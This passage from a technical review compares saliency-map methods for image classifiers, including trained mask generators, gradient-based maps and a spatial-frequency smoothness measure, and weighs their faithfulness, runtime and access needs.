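They present the small losses of 9% and 6% as a practical advantage, since a related classifier may not need a new generator. But the result also weakens the case that AHA's maps explain one particular classifier. For ViT-B/16, a generator never trained on this classifier scored 0.650, while MDA, which optimises for it directly, scored 0.624. Two similar classifiers may well use the same evidence when they are right. It is also possible that outlining the main object is enough for a high score with almost any accurate classifier.

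In a second experiment, Schinagl and colleagues introduced a known fault into ViT-B/16 by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuned classifier recognised every photograph of sunglasses with a circle. They explained this classifier with the generator they had trained for the original one. The generator's first map highlighted the usual features of the class. Over five refinement steps, which use gradients from the fine-tuned classifier, the highlight moved to the circle.

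The first map was bound to miss the circle, because the generator was not trained on the altered classifier. Still, an engineer who updated her classifier and kept the old generator would get a convincing map that did not show the fault. The gradient steps supplied the missing information. Schinagl and colleagues show this on example images but don't report whether integrated gradients, or a generator trained for the altered classifier, would have found the circle at once.

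Stalder and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether their Explainer's masks reflect the classifier's behaviour. For one photograph without a bottle, the Explainer produced a bottle mask, and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%. The masks for trains often include the tracks, which the classifier may well use. However, the strongest mask sometimes belongs to a class other than the one the classifier favours, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier.

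That could happen because the Explainer trains towards the true labels, an instance of the fixed-classifier regime that Senetaire and colleagues warn about. Stalder and colleagues defend the choice by noting that their classifiers make few false detections on the training images, so the labels and predictions mostly agree. Even the bottle is ambiguous, since two networks trained on the same photographs could independently make the same mistake.

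Pictures with two objects, as in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, would show whether a generator's masks depend on the classifier. One could train two classifiers on the same pictures, each to recognise a different object, and train a generator for each using that classifier's predictions. If both generators outlined both objects, the masks would mostly reflect the generators themselves. If each outlined only the object its classifier used, the masks would depend on the classifier, though the exact outline could still come from the generator.

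### Detail lost by smoothing gradients

Gradient-based maps have a different weakness, the explanation gap between a network and its smoothed version. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure it by splitting a map into spatial frequencies, where high frequencies correspond to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of map $e$'s power at frequency $\omega$, the map's expected frequency is

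$$\text{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Lower values mean smoother maps. The paper estimates the gap as the difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient. The table gives this gap, in the paper's units, for a small convolutional network and two ImageNet classifiers.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
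| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, its gap is about half the plain gradient's expected frequency of 0.263.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also propose making the classifier itself smoother. When they trained the small network with a rounded version of ReLU, the plain gradient's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, with no gap. But this requires training a different classifier, so it can't help explain one that is already frozen.

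A small gap is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where it misses a word like "wonderful" because the logit has levelled off. The frequencies don't record position, so shifting a map sideways, away from the evidence, leaves its gap unchanged. The measure also conflicts with the weight test. Grad-CAM passed that test but has a large gap. Guided backpropagation failed it but has no gap on ViT-B/16, probably because this transformer has no ReLU units for the method to alter.

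The study includes no trained generators, whose masks would probably have a large gap because the smoothness penalty removes fine detail. So this measure favours plain gradients by definition, much as sufficiency favours a generator trained to keep a score high.

### Time, access and classes

The methods also differ in what the engineer needs to run them. In the table below, the times for ViT-B/16 come from Schinagl and colleagues, and those for COCO-2014 with VGG-16 come from Stalder and colleagues. The two sets aren't comparable because Stalder and colleagues used an older graphics card.

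| Method | Time per explanation | Training | Needed for each new input | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | One forward and one backward pass | None | Gradients through the classifier | One per backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 s (ViT-B/16) | None | Gradients at many points | One per run |
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 s (ViT-B/16), 0.083 s (COCO) | None | Gradients and activations at a late layer | One per backward pass |
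| iGOS++ | 104 s (COCO) | None | Gradients over many steps | One per search |
| Explainer | 0.034 s (COCO) | Up to 2 days | The image | All at once, but close to empty for absent classes |
| DiffMask | One run of the model and a small network | 100 passes through the data for sentiment | The model's hidden states | Only the output the model gave |
| AHA | 0.016 s (ViT-B/16) | 4.5 hours on four graphics cards | The image and a class | One per pass |
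| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.55 s (ViT-B/16) | The same | The image, a class and gradients | One per refinement |

All the trained methods need gradients through the classifier during training, along with a large set of typical inputs. An engineer who can only send inputs to a classifier and receive probabilities can't use any method in the table, although RISE would still work. After training, the Explainer and unrefined AHA no longer need the classifier.

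Generators save a lot of time compared with a separate search for each image. On COCO-2014, the Explainer saves enough time to offset its two days of training after about 1,700 images when compared with iGOS++, but only after about 3.5 million when compared with Grad-CAM. AHA takes less total time, including training, than MDA after about 1,200 images and than integrated gradients after about 69,000. It never takes less than Grad-CAM or LeGrad, which are faster for every image, and with three refinement steps it is also slower than integrated gradients. A generator must be retrained whenever the classifier is replaced, whereas gradient-based methods work on the new classifier immediately.
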